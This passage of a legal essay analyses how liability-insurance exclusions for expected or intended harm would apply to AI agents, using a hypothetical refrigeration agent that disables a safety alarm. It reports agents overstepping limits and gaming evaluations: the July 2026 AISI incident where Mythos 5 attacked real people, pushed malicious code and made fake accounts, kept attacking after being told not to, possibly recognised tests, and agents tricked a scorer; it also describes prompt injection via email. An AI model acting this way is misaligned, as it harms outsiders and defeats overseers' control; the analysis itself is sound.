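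The UK Supreme Court held that an act was "deliberate" if it was intended to cause some injury, however slight. It reasoned that cover should not depend on whether a doorman who meant to break a man's nose did only that or caused a worse injury. But the court refused to include recklessness, because the ordinary meaning of "deliberate" does not cover it and excluding reckless acts would have removed much of the cover that a door-security firm buys. No court had found that Marcius meant to hurt Grant, so the insurer had to pay.

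### "The insured" and "any insured"

The exclusion in *Burnett* shows that an insurer can make other people's intentions count by naming those people. It can also do so less visibly, by changing the word before "insured". In California, an exclusion for acts of "the insured" applies to the insured who committed them, while one for acts of "an insured" or "any insured" ordinarily applies to everyone on the policy once one of them commits such an act.

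The Supreme Court of California considered how far that rule goes in *Minkler v. Safeco Ins* (2010). Scott Minkler alleged that David Schwartz, his Little League baseball coach, had molested him for years, sometimes in the home of David's mother, Betty. He sued Betty for failing to stop it. Her home insurance also covered David because he lived with her. The policy excluded injury "expected or intended by an insured", along with injury that was the foreseeable result of an act an insured intended. On its own, that exclusion would have removed Betty's cover because of what David did.

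But the policy also stated that the insurance "applies separately to each insured". The court found the two provisions ambiguous when read together, and adopted the reading an ordinary policyholder would expect. Betty kept her cover unless her own conduct fell within the exclusion. The court acknowledged that more decisions elsewhere had gone the other way, and some of those treated "any insured" as clear even if "an insured" was not. It also limited its ruling, so a separation clause will not override every exclusion written in collective terms.

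None of this affects a deployer under the standard CGL form, which uses the phrase "the insured" and does not make the agent an insured. It could matter if insurers rewrite their definitions. Suppose the warehouse's broker persuades an insurer to list the refrigeration agent as an additional insured, so that nobody can later argue that the agent's work falls outside the policy. The listing does not benefit the agent, because it cannot owe anyone damages. The warehouse probably keeps the same coverage if the exclusion still refers to "the insured".

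If the exclusion says "any insured", though, the insurer could use the endorsement to argue that the agent's deliberate step ends cover for everybody, and in many states the separation clause might not prevent this. Under wording like Betty's, the insurer would only have to show that the agent intended an act, such as switching off an alarm, and that injury was a foreseeable result. It would not have to show that the agent meant to injure anyone.

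Defining the agent as an "employee" would have a milder effect under an exclusion like the one in *Burnett*, because the insurer would need to prove an intention to injure. An agent that disabled an alarm to save electricity was at worst reckless. All these arguments assume that software can intend something in the legal sense, which is doubtful. Defining the agent as an employee might also help the business under a crime policy that pays for theft by employees, so a broker who changes the definition in one policy should check the others.

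### Whose mind is the company's

A company can expect or intend something only through people. The courts in the American cases did not have to decide which people's state of mind counted, because King traded in his own name and nobody suggested that the owners of the firm in *Ledesma* wanted a child to be harmed. In England, the Court of Appeal had to decide this in *KR & Ors v Royal & Sun Alliance Plc* (2006).

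John Allen founded a group of children's homes, mostly in North Wales, and his company took over the business in 1973. He was its chief executive until 1991 and held most of the shares until 1989. He sexually abused boys in the homes, and other staff were routinely violent to residents. A trial judge found the company liable for negligence in running the homes. The company was by then in liquidation, and six former residents who had won damages claimed against its insurer.

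The policy originally excluded injury resulting from a deliberate act or omission "of the insured", if the injury could reasonably have been expected. In 1981 the insurer widened the exclusion to include the deliberate acts of partners, directors and managerial employees. The first judge to hear the insurance case ruled for the residents, because he thought the root of their claims was the company's negligence and the abusers had acted for their own ends.

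The Court of Appeal rejected that approach. For each injury, it considered whether the law should treat the person who inflicted it as the company. This is a question of attribution, which treats a person's act or intention as the company's own, whereas vicarious liability makes a company pay for an employee's wrong. The court quoted Lord Denning's comparison of a company to a body, with a brain that directs it and hands that do the work. Directors and senior managers usually count as the brain. A board can also delegate some of its functions so completely that the delegate acts as the company within that area. But a senior title may not be enough, and a court must look at who controlled the particular matter.

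Insurance Law Monthly's *Coverage for deliberate acts* reports that the court attributed Allen's acts to the company, which therefore could not recover for the losses they caused. Ong's *Company abuse* calls this an exceptional case of attribution. Few businesses have one person who dominates them as Allen dominated this company.

Two other parts of the judgment bear on AI agents. The insurer argued that Allen had deliberately created a regime that allowed abuse, so every assault by anyone was the company's deliberate act. The court rejected this because the trial judge had found negligence, not a plan. An insurer that accuses a deployer of a reckless culture would face the same difficulty unless it had evidence that someone senior wanted the harm. The second part is worse for policyholders. In English law, if a loss has two simultaneous causes and the policy expressly excludes one of them,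 the insurer does not pay. So if an excluded act caused the injury, the company cannot restore its cover by showing that it was also negligent.

Suppose an engineer at the warehouse writes the agent's instructions and, under pressure to show savings, adds a line telling it to work around anything that interrupts the night-time settings, realising that it might switch off the alarm. In Denning's comparison the engineer is one of the company's hands, so under an exclusion limited to "the insured" this knowledge would probably not count as the company's. It would count under an exclusion that also names employees, but if the wording is like that in *Burnett*, the insurer would have to prove that the engineer meant to cause injury, not just that the engineer knew of the risk and hoped nothing would go wrong.

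**The manager.** The plant manager approves the instructions. The 1981 wording in *KR* would expressly apply to managerial employees. Without such wording, the question is how much authority the manager had. A manager with full control of the refrigeration plant may well count as the company for this purpose, but one who only initials a form before passing it to a superior does not. Even a manager who counts as the company approved the instructions without choosing to cause an injury. The company's cover is still at risk under wording like that in *KR*, where a deliberate act is enough if the injury "could reasonably have been expected". If the agent had silenced alarms during a trial run and the manager had read the results, the insurer would have a serious argument.

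**The director.** A director receives two reports that the alarm is off and does nothing. Attribution is easiest here, but ignoring a warning normally looks like carelessness or recklessness, and recklessness was not enough to make an act "deliberate" in *Burnett*. But the exclusion in that case also included "wilful default or neglect", and the UK Supreme Court accepted that "wilful" may include recklessness when it describes a breach of duty. The exclusion in *KR* covered deliberate omissions. A director who read the reports and decided to leave the alarm off until the quarter's energy figures were in could fall within either clause, while one who never opened them probably would not.

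The relevant knowledge may also be spread among several people. The engineer may have known that the agent could reach the alarm and the manager that the plant was unreliable, while the director had heard of agents bypassing controls at other companies. *KR* gives little support to an insurer that wants to add these together and say the company knew everything, because the courts in the decisions it relies on looked for an identifiable person in control of the matter. The combined knowledge would still be good evidence that the warehouse was badly run, which is a reason to hold it liable in negligence.

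### The bar on insuring wilful harm

Some harm is uninsurable whatever the policy wording. In California, section 533 of the Insurance Code, which courts read into every policy, relieves an insurer of liability for a loss that the insured caused by a wilful act, but not for one caused by negligence. English law has a similar but less absolute rule. As a Scottish judge noted in the *Burnett* litigation, insurance does not cover loss that the insured deliberately or wilfully inflicts, at least not without an express or necessarily implied term providing that cover.

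Section 533 applies to the insured's own wilful act. In *Ledesma* the parties agreed that the section barred cover for the abuser, but the employer could still have cover for its negligence. The Supreme Court of California had explained in *Minkler* that the public policy against insuring one's own sexual misconduct does not extend to people whose "mere negligence" contributed to it, and that there is no overriding reason to deny a victim compensation from insurance that the negligent person bought. California courts have also generally allowed cover for people who are only vicariously liable, because they have committed no wilful act themselves.

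Insurers object that this encourages people to ignore wrongdoing. Safeco warned in *Minkler* that homeowners would turn a "blind eye" to abuse and that claimants would present intentional wrongs as negligent supervision to collect from an insurance policy. The court did not dismiss either concern, but said it had to interpret the policy as written. In *Ledesma* it added that the threat of liability remains a significant deterrent even for an insured employer. That seems right for a business with a large retention and a premium that rises after a claim, but it is less convincing for one with neither.

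Section 533 should therefore rarely bar coverage for a deployer whose agent did something nobody at the company wanted. Safeco's second worry is also weaker here. A claimant who says the warehouse supervised its agent badly isn't disguising a claim against the agent, because no such claim exists. The section would apply if the company used the agent to do wilful harm, for instance by instructing it to sabotage a competitor's systems. The agent would then be a tool like any other, so it would not matter that no employee carried out the individual steps.

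### How well the comparison with employees holds

The reasoning in the employee cases applies better to AI agents than to employees in one respect, because an agent cannot be personally liable. Lopez, Marcius and the man in *Ledesma* could each be held liable for what they did, so an insurer could argue that the claim against the employer merely derived from the employee's wrong. If the warehouse is liable for harm caused by an agent, it will usually be for its own negligence, which is the kind of liability that the courts in *King*, *Ledesma* and *Minkler* found easiest to treat as covered. The question that the Texas court left open, about purely vicarious liability, would arise only if courts began to treat an agent's acts like an employee's.

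They also fit worse because, under the standpoint rule, each person's state of mind is considered separately, and an employee plainly has a mind of his own. The superintendent in *Ledesma* had motives that his employer neither gave him nor shared. The warehouse gave its agent a goal, and the agent had no wages, grudges or desires that could conflict with it. An insurer can argue that the warehouse's standpoint was the only one, and that the agent was a tool carrying out what the warehouse wanted.

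Treating the agent's step as the warehouse's act does not show that the warehouse intended to injure a visitor. A builder whose excavator cuts through a gas pipe meant to dig, but it does not follow that he meant to hit the pipe. The argument hurts the warehouse more under California's test for an accident. If switching off the alarm counts as the warehouse's own deliberate act, the warehouse loses the independent event that saved the employer in *Ledesma*, and its position comes closer to Meta's.

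*Burnett* is the more useful comparison for an agent that pursues its assigned goal too hard. Marcius was trying to do his job of controlling a troublesome customer, not acting out of private malice, but he used a method his training ruled out. The court still judged "accidental" from the employer's point of view. It also thought cover made commercial sense because force is an ordinary risk of running a door-security business. A warehouse operator that had told its insurer about the refrigeration agent could argue much the same about the agent exceeding its instructions. That argument is harder to make if the insurer thought it was covering a cold store run by people.

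The evidence also differs, because a deployer writes the agent's instructions and they survive, while an employer can't write an employee's motives. An instruction to "cut energy costs" suggests nothing worse than carelessness. "Cut energy costs whatever the safety system does" looks much more like the board's aggressive policy towards troublesome customers, and an insurer would quote it as proof of what the company itself intended. A written order to leave the alarm alone would be evidence against such intent, just as Marcius's training helped to separate his conduct from what his employer wanted.

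When an agent in the July incident wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized", the note was evidence of OpenAI's state of mind only if someone there with enough authority had read it. Once such a person reads such a warning and lets the agent continue, the insurer can argue that the company expected the harm. This creates an awkward incentive, because a deployer that never reads its agent's logs may be negligent but still insured, while one that reads them and does nothing risks losing its cover. A deployer that reads them and intervenes is in a better position than either, because it may prevent the injury and, if it fails, can show that it tried.

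## How much foresight makes harm expected

A manager who reads a warning in an agent's log and leaves the agent running has not set out to hurt anyone. So the insurer has to rely on the word "expected" to refuse the claim under the expected or intended exclusion.

Intending harm means aiming at it, as an end or as a step towards one. Expecting harm means believing that it will happen, whether or not anyone wants it. A demolition firm that knows its next blast will crack the neighbour's windows expects the cracks, although it gains nothing from them. The exclusion applies to injury or damage that the insured expected, so expecting an agent to misbehave isn't enough.

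Courts disagree about how sure of harm the insured must have been, and about whether to count what it should have realised. Policyholders do best when courts ask what the insured actually believed. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), a California appeal court held that damage is expected if the insured knew or believed that its conduct was substantially certain or highly likely to cause that kind of damage. An insured that honestly but unreasonably thought harm was unlikely keeps cover under this test, though in California it must first meet the state's strict test for an accident. Other courts insist on substantial certainty, and some of them assume that the insured knew what a reasonable person in its position would have known. The best-known lower standard comes from a dispute about a sewage pump.

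### The pump at Carter Lake

On 26 February 1975, a pump in Carter Lake, Iowa, overloaded and shut off. Raw sewage flooded the basement of William Mecseji's house, the lowest point in the local drainage system. Maintenance staff reset the pump, but the same failure flooded the basement three more times that summer and twice in December. A jury awarded the Mecsejis $11,404.14 against the city, which claimed on its general liability policy with Aetna.

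In *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co* (1979), Aetna argued that reasonably foreseeable damage is expected damage. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeal court applying Iowa law, rejected that argument because proving the city negligent would also defeat its cover. California's rule on foreseeable harm faces the same objection. Aetna had turned down the Mecsejis' first claim, for $418.12, because it thought the city had not been negligent, but it later refused to pay the city on the ground that the city had, in effect, been negligent.

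The court held that even unintended damage is expected, and so not accidental, if the insured knew or should have known that there was a "substantial probability" of it. In a footnote, the court explained that the signs must be strong enough to warn a reasonably prudent person that the damage is "highly likely to occur". By that standard, the first flood was an accident and the other five were not. The city knew the cause after February, and it took a "calculated risk" by carrying on without replacing the equipment or fitting an alarm. In January 1976 it installed an alarm that rang in the police station. The pump stopped several more times after that, but staff restarted it before any sewage backed up.

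(Aetna still had to pay for the first four floods, because it had run the city's defence for about six months before warning that it might refuse cover. An insurer that takes on the defence of an AI claim before anyone has studied the transcripts should reserve its rights at the start.)

The court put the chance of another flood on any particular day at about 2%, with hindsight, but thought another flood "at some time" was substantially probable. Both can be true. If each day is independent, a 2% daily chance means the chance of at least one flood is about 45% over a month and 94% over the 138 days that passed before the second flood. Almost any small risk becomes probable over a long enough period, and the opinion contains no rule for choosing the period.

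Other courts are more tolerant of calculated risks. In *City of Johnstown v. Bankers Standard* (1989), the Second Circuit, applying New York law, held that damage was not expected merely because the insured had been warned it was possible and decided to carry on.

Suppose the warehouse's staff find the alarm off and switch it back on without changing the agent, much as Carter Lake's staff reset the pump. An insurer could fairly say that the agent was highly likely to switch the alarm off again. But a disabled alarm injures nobody unless the plant also fails. If the plant develops a serious fault about once a year, and the staff always notice a disabled alarm within two days, the chance of a fault while it is off is about half a percent. If they leave the alarm off for a year, the chance is about 63%. The insurer's case depends much more on how long the alarm stayed off than on how predictable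 the agent was.

### What the insured knew when it bought the policy

The exclusion concerns what the insured expected when it acted, but insurers also have defences based on what the insured knew when the policy began. Under the known-loss rule, nobody can insure a loss they know has already happened, and some courts extend this to losses the insured knew were highly likely. The current CGL form has a narrower written version, which removes cover if certain people at the business, including employees authorised to report claims, knew before the policy period that some or all of the injury or damage had already occurred.

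Suppose a warehouse buys a policy on 1 January, knowing that its agent disabled an alarm in December. The written rule does not affect its cover, because the warehouse knows of a hazard but not of any injury. If the warehouse knew that leaking refrigerant had already begun to damage a neighbour's building, it would have no cover for that damage, even the part that continued after 1 January.

Non-disclosure is more dangerous for the business, because it can void the whole policy. In many US states an applicant only has to answer the insurer's questions honestly, although California is stricter. In England, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask further questions. If a failure to disclose was neither deliberate nor reckless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would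 have done had it known. For example, an insurer that would have charged double the premium can pay only half the claim.

A deployer that has a record of a bad trial run should therefore disclose it to the insurer, even though the disclosure documents what the deployer knew. An insurer that sold the policy after reading about the trial will struggle to argue later that neither side meant to cover that kind of failure.

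### Whether a known failure rate is an expectation

Suppose an agent commits one harmful act per million tasks, and both its developer and its deployer know this. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Tasks in a year | Average number of harmful acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (the deployer) | 0.02 | about 2% |
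| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 50 million (the developer, across all customers) | 50 | practically 100% |

The deployer does not expect harm under any of the standards above, since it would have to run the agent for about 35 years before a harmful act became more likely than not. The developer, however, can be practically certain that its agent will harm somebody this year. If a court reads the phrase "at some time" literally, the developer expects the harm and has no cover.

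This can't be right as a general rule. A company that makes ten million kettles a year knows that a few will catch fire, and a haulier with thousands of lorries knows that some will hit people. Both buy liability insurance from insurers who know the same statistics and use them to set the premium. If knowing the rate were enough to make the harm expected, a kettle maker could lose its cover by growing, while a small rival selling an identical kettle kept its own.

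"Expected" is better read as referring to the injury behind the claim, or to a narrow group of injuries that the insured could have identified beforehand. Carter Lake could have identified the house, the pump and the reason, but the kettle maker cannot say whose kitchen will burn. The kettle maker's position changes if it finds that one batch has a faulty thermostat and ships the batch anyway, because it then knows of a defect that makes fires highly likely and could have kept those kettles off the market, even though it still cannot name the victims.

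An agent's failures may well come in batches too. One in a million is an average, and the agent could still misbehave most of the time on a small class of tasks, such as those it can't finish by permitted means. Suppose all 50 of the developer's harmful acts arise in 100 tasks of one recognisable kind. A deployer that assigns such a task faces an even chance of harm, and once it knows this, it can't use the average to argue that the harm was unexpected.

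### What the July test showed, and to whom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found what looks like such a class of tasks in July 2026. It set agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs went out of scope.

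AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". An insurer would recognise this as a calculated risk, but before July AISI had no earlier episode to learn from. If it had then continued with the same settings, another five runs of Mythos 5 would have carried about a 69% chance of another episode, based on a rate of nine in 43 runs. Instead it stopped the tests and began tightening its controls. Expecting an attack is also not quite the same as expecting a loss, since the worst attempts in July failed.

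In a follow-up in October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They then tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in between zero and 8%.

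Anthropic had some warning before any of this. In its June system card, the safety document published with a model, it acknowledged that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. That describes a tendency but not its consequences. By 4 August at the latest, when AISI published its report, Anthropic knew much more specifically how this model behaved on hard security tasks with open internet access and no cyber filters. It also knew of similar incidents in its own testing. In September Anthropic reported that a review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts had found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. All four came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. This, too, looks more like a bad batch than failures spread thinly across all tasks.

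A warehouse operator that read the same documents would have learned that agents can do this, but not that its refrigeration agent probably would. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how far their results apply beyond hacking challenges, and only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts. A security firm that runs Mythos 5 against difficult targets with the filters off and the internet open is in a different position, because the documents would have described its own line of work.

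Two of the October findings do matter to the warehouse. First, a deployer who has read the research can't assume that an agent will always obey a written order to leave the alarm alone, although the order in the experiment was in the summary of earlier work and most deployers would put theirs in the main instructions. Second, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that its target was simulated, and a manager who reads such reasoning in a log may be falsely reassured. Under an actual-belief standard, a manager who believed the reasoning did not expect harm. Under the Eighth Circuit's test, a court would also consider whether the manager should have recognized that the reasoning was bad.

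### Selling or using an agent after a warning

An insurer could argue that a business which goes ahead after results like these expects the harm. Carter Lake lost its cover after a single flood, and a developer with a measured attack rate has far more evidence of the risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before the model's public release, in which the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. If OpenAI had those results when it released the model, an insurer would say that OpenAI chose to bear the consequences.

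The developer replies that a party can know of a risk without expecting a loss. Testers choose situations in which misconduct is tempting, often with the safeguards off, so their figures are a poor guide to ordinary work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a failure rate of 0.8% on a test of destructive actions, down from 25% and 8.2% for two older models. Applying the 0.8% rate to the deployer's 20,000 tasks would wrongly predict 160 destructive acts a year, too many for anyone to keep using the agent.

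The word "expected" may cause trouble because it means different things in risk analysis and insurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". In risk analysis, expected harm is the average severity of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so it is above zero for any product that could hurt someone. In an insurance policy, "expected" describes a belief that the harm will happen. An insurer's lawyer might present a developer's estimate of expected harm as an admission that the developer believed harm would happen, so developers would be wise to define the term in these reports.

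I would not call the reply a complete answer, and neither should a developer.

The argument that the harm was unexpected weakens as the warning more closely matches what the insured is doing. It largely fails once the same agent has done the same thing in the same setting and the insured has not used an affordable remedy.

Mythos 5.1, the successor model, attempted delivery in only 0.3% of samples, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether its behaviour had improved or whether it had more often recognised that it was being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A developer that relies on the 0.3% figure knows that the true rate may be higher, but this is far from knowing that harm is highly likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September does not show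 such knowledge either. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Whether the rule discourages testing

If a test result can make a business lose its cover, the business has a reason not to run the test. As with unread logs, this incentive is strongest where courts consider only what the business actually believed. A "should have known" standard is worse for policyholders in general, but it puts those that test at less of a disadvantage, because ignorance protects their rivals less. The incentive remains, because an insurer will find it hard to prove what a test would have shown. English disclosure law leaves the same gap, since it requires a business to make a reasonable search of the information available to it, and a test that nobody ran produces no results to find.

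A business's response to a bad test result matters more than the result itself. Under the Eighth Circuit's test, damage is no longer expected once its probability is less than substantial, so a developer that finds a fault, fixes it and tests again has a stronger claim to coverage. Carter Lake would probably have been covered for a flood in 1976 if its new alarm had failed for an unrelated reason.

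A fault is harder to deal with when the developer can measure it but can't yet remove it. The developer can restrict the agent to settings where the fault rarely appears, or disclose the test results and ask the insurer to agree in writing that the results alone do not make later harm expected. Insurers have a reason to agree because they want test data for pricing. Without such a term, the developer's lawyers may well advise it to test less or record less.

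## Whether an AI agent can intend anything

A developer's lawyers would rather not keep the text in which an agent explains its steps. An insurer that obtains this text may argue that the agent itself meant to do harm. That argument fails under the standard CGL exclusion, because only the insured's standpoint counts. It could succeed under exclusions that also name employees. It could also affect the outcome of the California test for an accident, which depends on how a court describes the step that led to the injury.

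### Ends, means and side effects

Suppose a shopkeeper in debt burns down his shop for the insurance money, knowing that the flat upstairs will burn too. The money is his end, the fire is his means, and the loss of the flat is a side effect he accepts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, quoted in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), thought it "nonsense" to deny intending the means to one's own end, so on her view he intended the fire as well as the money. US tort law also treats the loss of the flat as intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as if he had desired it.

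The warehouse agent's end was a lower energy bill, and its means was switching off the alarm. Leaving staff without a warning was a certain side effect. The spoiled stock and the visitor's injury don't fit any of these categories, because they also required a fault in the plant, and the log contains no sign that the agent had considered that possibility. If it had, it would have been taking a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to intent.

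We can say that the agent chose a means without believing that it wanted anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, calls agents goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. It does not claim that they feel satisfaction or fear. Having a goal in this sense is enough to distinguish means from side effects.

### Judging the people instead

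Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape liability by using software that has no intentions. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonableness, even where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting recklessly or on purpose. The usual reason for examining a defendant's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom, for example by not frightening speakers into silence, and a program has no such freedom to protect.

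Critics have attacked this position from opposite sides. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that software does not become an agent in the legal sense by looking and acting like one. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of flatly denying that AI can have intentions. They think this denial overlooks how often courts infer or construct intent, as they do with companies. But Ayres and Balkin also construct intent, so the disagreement is smaller than this criticism suggests.

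I think the more serious problem would arise if a court interpreting an insurance policy borrowed the presumption from liability law that an agent intends every foreseeable consequence. If the court then attributed that intention to the deployer, the exclusion for intended harm would remove cover for most negligence, a result the Eighth Circuit refused to accept in *Carter Lake*. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds a similar circularity in the EU's AI Act, under which a developer can be said to intend an outcome because it was foreseeable.

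Ayres and Balkin do not propose this for insurance, and Gervais and Nay's view of legal intent provides a good reason against it. They regard intent as a tool that serves different purposes in different areas of law. In a liability policy its main purpose is to limit moral hazard, so an insurer has little reason to deny the deployer coverage when only the agent intended the harm.

### Reading the agent as evidence about people

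Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would examine the agent only to learn about the people behind it. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction. It is meant to let a court look past the software to whoever shaped it, whereas a company's separate legal personality can shield the people behind the company.

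To determine intent, a court would look at what the developer rewarded in training, the data it used and the goal it built the system to pursue. A reward for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise engagement "at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence.

The proxy for foresight is more dangerous for policyholders. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable if its own system predicted the harm and logged the prediction. They compare such logs to the internal cost-benefit memos used against Ford over the Pinto's fuel system. If the warehouse agent had logged that a plant fault would spoil the stock while the alarm was off, an insurer would argue that the warehouse should have known. That argument would help the insurer only in courts that apply a "should have known" standard.

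The approach is least reliable when an agent does something its developer did not want. For example, a court that inferred OpenAI's intent from the July agents' attempts to trick the scorer would reach the wrong conclusion.

Hilbert argues that people chose the objective, the training data and the setting, so what an AI agent does can always be traced back to human intentions. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chose the odds but not the roll. He would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and what they should have foreseen. That is a sensible way to share out liability. For insurance cover, though, the die comparison favours the policyholder, because a person can set the odds of an outcome without intending it.

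### Measuring intention from the available choices

Some researchers try to measure intention from behaviour. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of foresight, purpose, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the scores. The average describes how strongly a system pursues goals in general, but it would not show whether the system meant to cause a particular injury. Chiappetta and Mahari also say that nobody has yet validated the test and that systems might game it.

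Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, ask about one event at a time, such as a collision. Their method works as follows:

1. Build a model of the situation, with the actions open to the agent and the probability of each result.
2. Calculate the highest and lowest probability of the event that any reasonable way of acting could produce, *P*max and *P*min.
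3. Calculate the probability given how this agent acts, *P*agent.
4. Work out the scope of agency, *P*max − *P*min, which is how much influence the agent had.
5. Work out the intention quotient, (*P*agent − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

A quotient near 1 means the agent acted almost as if it were trying to bring the event about. This counts as evidence only if the agent had enough influence over the event, which the scope measures. In their example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Across 21 scenarios the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, which met their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, explains that this car was programmed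 to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A reckless car had a quotient of 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. A cautious car had a quotient of 0.14.

The warehouse shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. Assume, as before, that the plant has a serious fault about once a year, and that with the alarm on, staff save the stock 99 times out of 100. For one weekend, the figures are roughly these:

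| Event | *P*min | *P*agent | *P*max | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is off | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The stock spoils (the agent could also have stopped the compressors) | 0.005% | 0.55% | 100% | about 1 | about 0.005 |
| The stock spoils (stopping the compressors is ruled out as unreasonable) | 0.005% | 0.55% | 0.55% | about 0.005 | 1 |

The agent clearly aimed to disable the alarm. If the comparison includes the option of stopping the compressors, the agent just as clearly did not aim to spoil the stock, because stopping them would have been a far surer way to do it. If an expert excludes that option, the quotient jumps to 1, but the agent then had too little influence to support any conclusion. An insurer's expert would have a reason to exclude it, since the insurer is better off with no conclusion than with a finding that the agent did not aim to spoil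 the stock.

The method also ignores what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads "30" on speed signs as "80" and so appears to speed on purpose in slow areas. He defends the result because the danger to other road users is the same, but insurance law distinguishes a mistake from a choice. The quotient also cannot separate a means from an unavoidable side effect, so the lack of a warning to staff would score 1, the same as the disabled alarm. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) argues that a court needs the agent's own model of the world to tell intent from recklessness. Nobody can simply look up the world model of an agent built on a large language model.

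### Tool, employee or outsider

Treating the agent as **a tool** fits current law most closely, because the law treats software as property. In states that look at the result, the visitor's injury remains an accident. In California, the insurer would argue that the warehouse used a tool to switch off its own alarm. The warehouse would answer that the tool did something nobody had set it to do, like a forklift that lurches forward. The exclusion is hard for the insurer to use, because a tool has no standpoint and only the expectations and intentions of the people involved count.

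If an AI agent is treated as something like an employee, the deployer could borrow from the employee-wrong cases and argue that its careless choice or supervision of the agent led to an accident. The standard exclusion would still depend on the deployer's own state of mind, but an exclusion that names employees might apply to the agent. The comparison has a weak legal basis, because an agency relationship requires both sides to consent and software cannot. Hilbert describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about AI screening of job applicants, as holding a company liable for its agent. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, say the ruling only allowed a claim to proceed. The alleged agent was the company that supplied the software, not the software itself.

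An AI agent could be treated as something like an outsider. Burgess (2026) comes closest to this view in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a system which makes its own decisions is responsible for its own choices, although he leaves ultimate responsibility with its owner. When an outsider causes harm deliberately, such as a vandal cutting a power cable, it is usually an accident from the insured's side, and the standard exclusion does not apply. This classification would be the most favourable for cover, but it is the hardest to defend, because the warehouse installed the agent, set its goal and gave it access to the alarm. Blycha and colleagues add that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Treating the agent as an outsider would also weaken the visitor's claim, because a business is liable for harm an outsider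 does only if it should have guarded against it.

The classification therefore makes little difference to the standard exclusion. It matters mostly in California, and under policies with broader wording.

### Four versions of the disabled alarm

Suppose first that the agent made no decision, and that a coding error in a software update turned off the alarm whenever the agent changed a temperature. In California this could change the outcome, because the error is inadvertent, like a misprint. In a state where courts look at the result, the injury was already an accident, so the error changes only the evidence.

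Now suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's email, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent reads it and switches off the alarm. A stranger's decision now comes between the warehouse and the injury, so the warehouse has a better argument in California that something independent happened. Hilbert thinks responsibility could shift towards the attacker, though a company with poor safeguards would remain liable. The attack may also trigger cyber exclusions or matter under policies that require malice, so it can change cover in any state.

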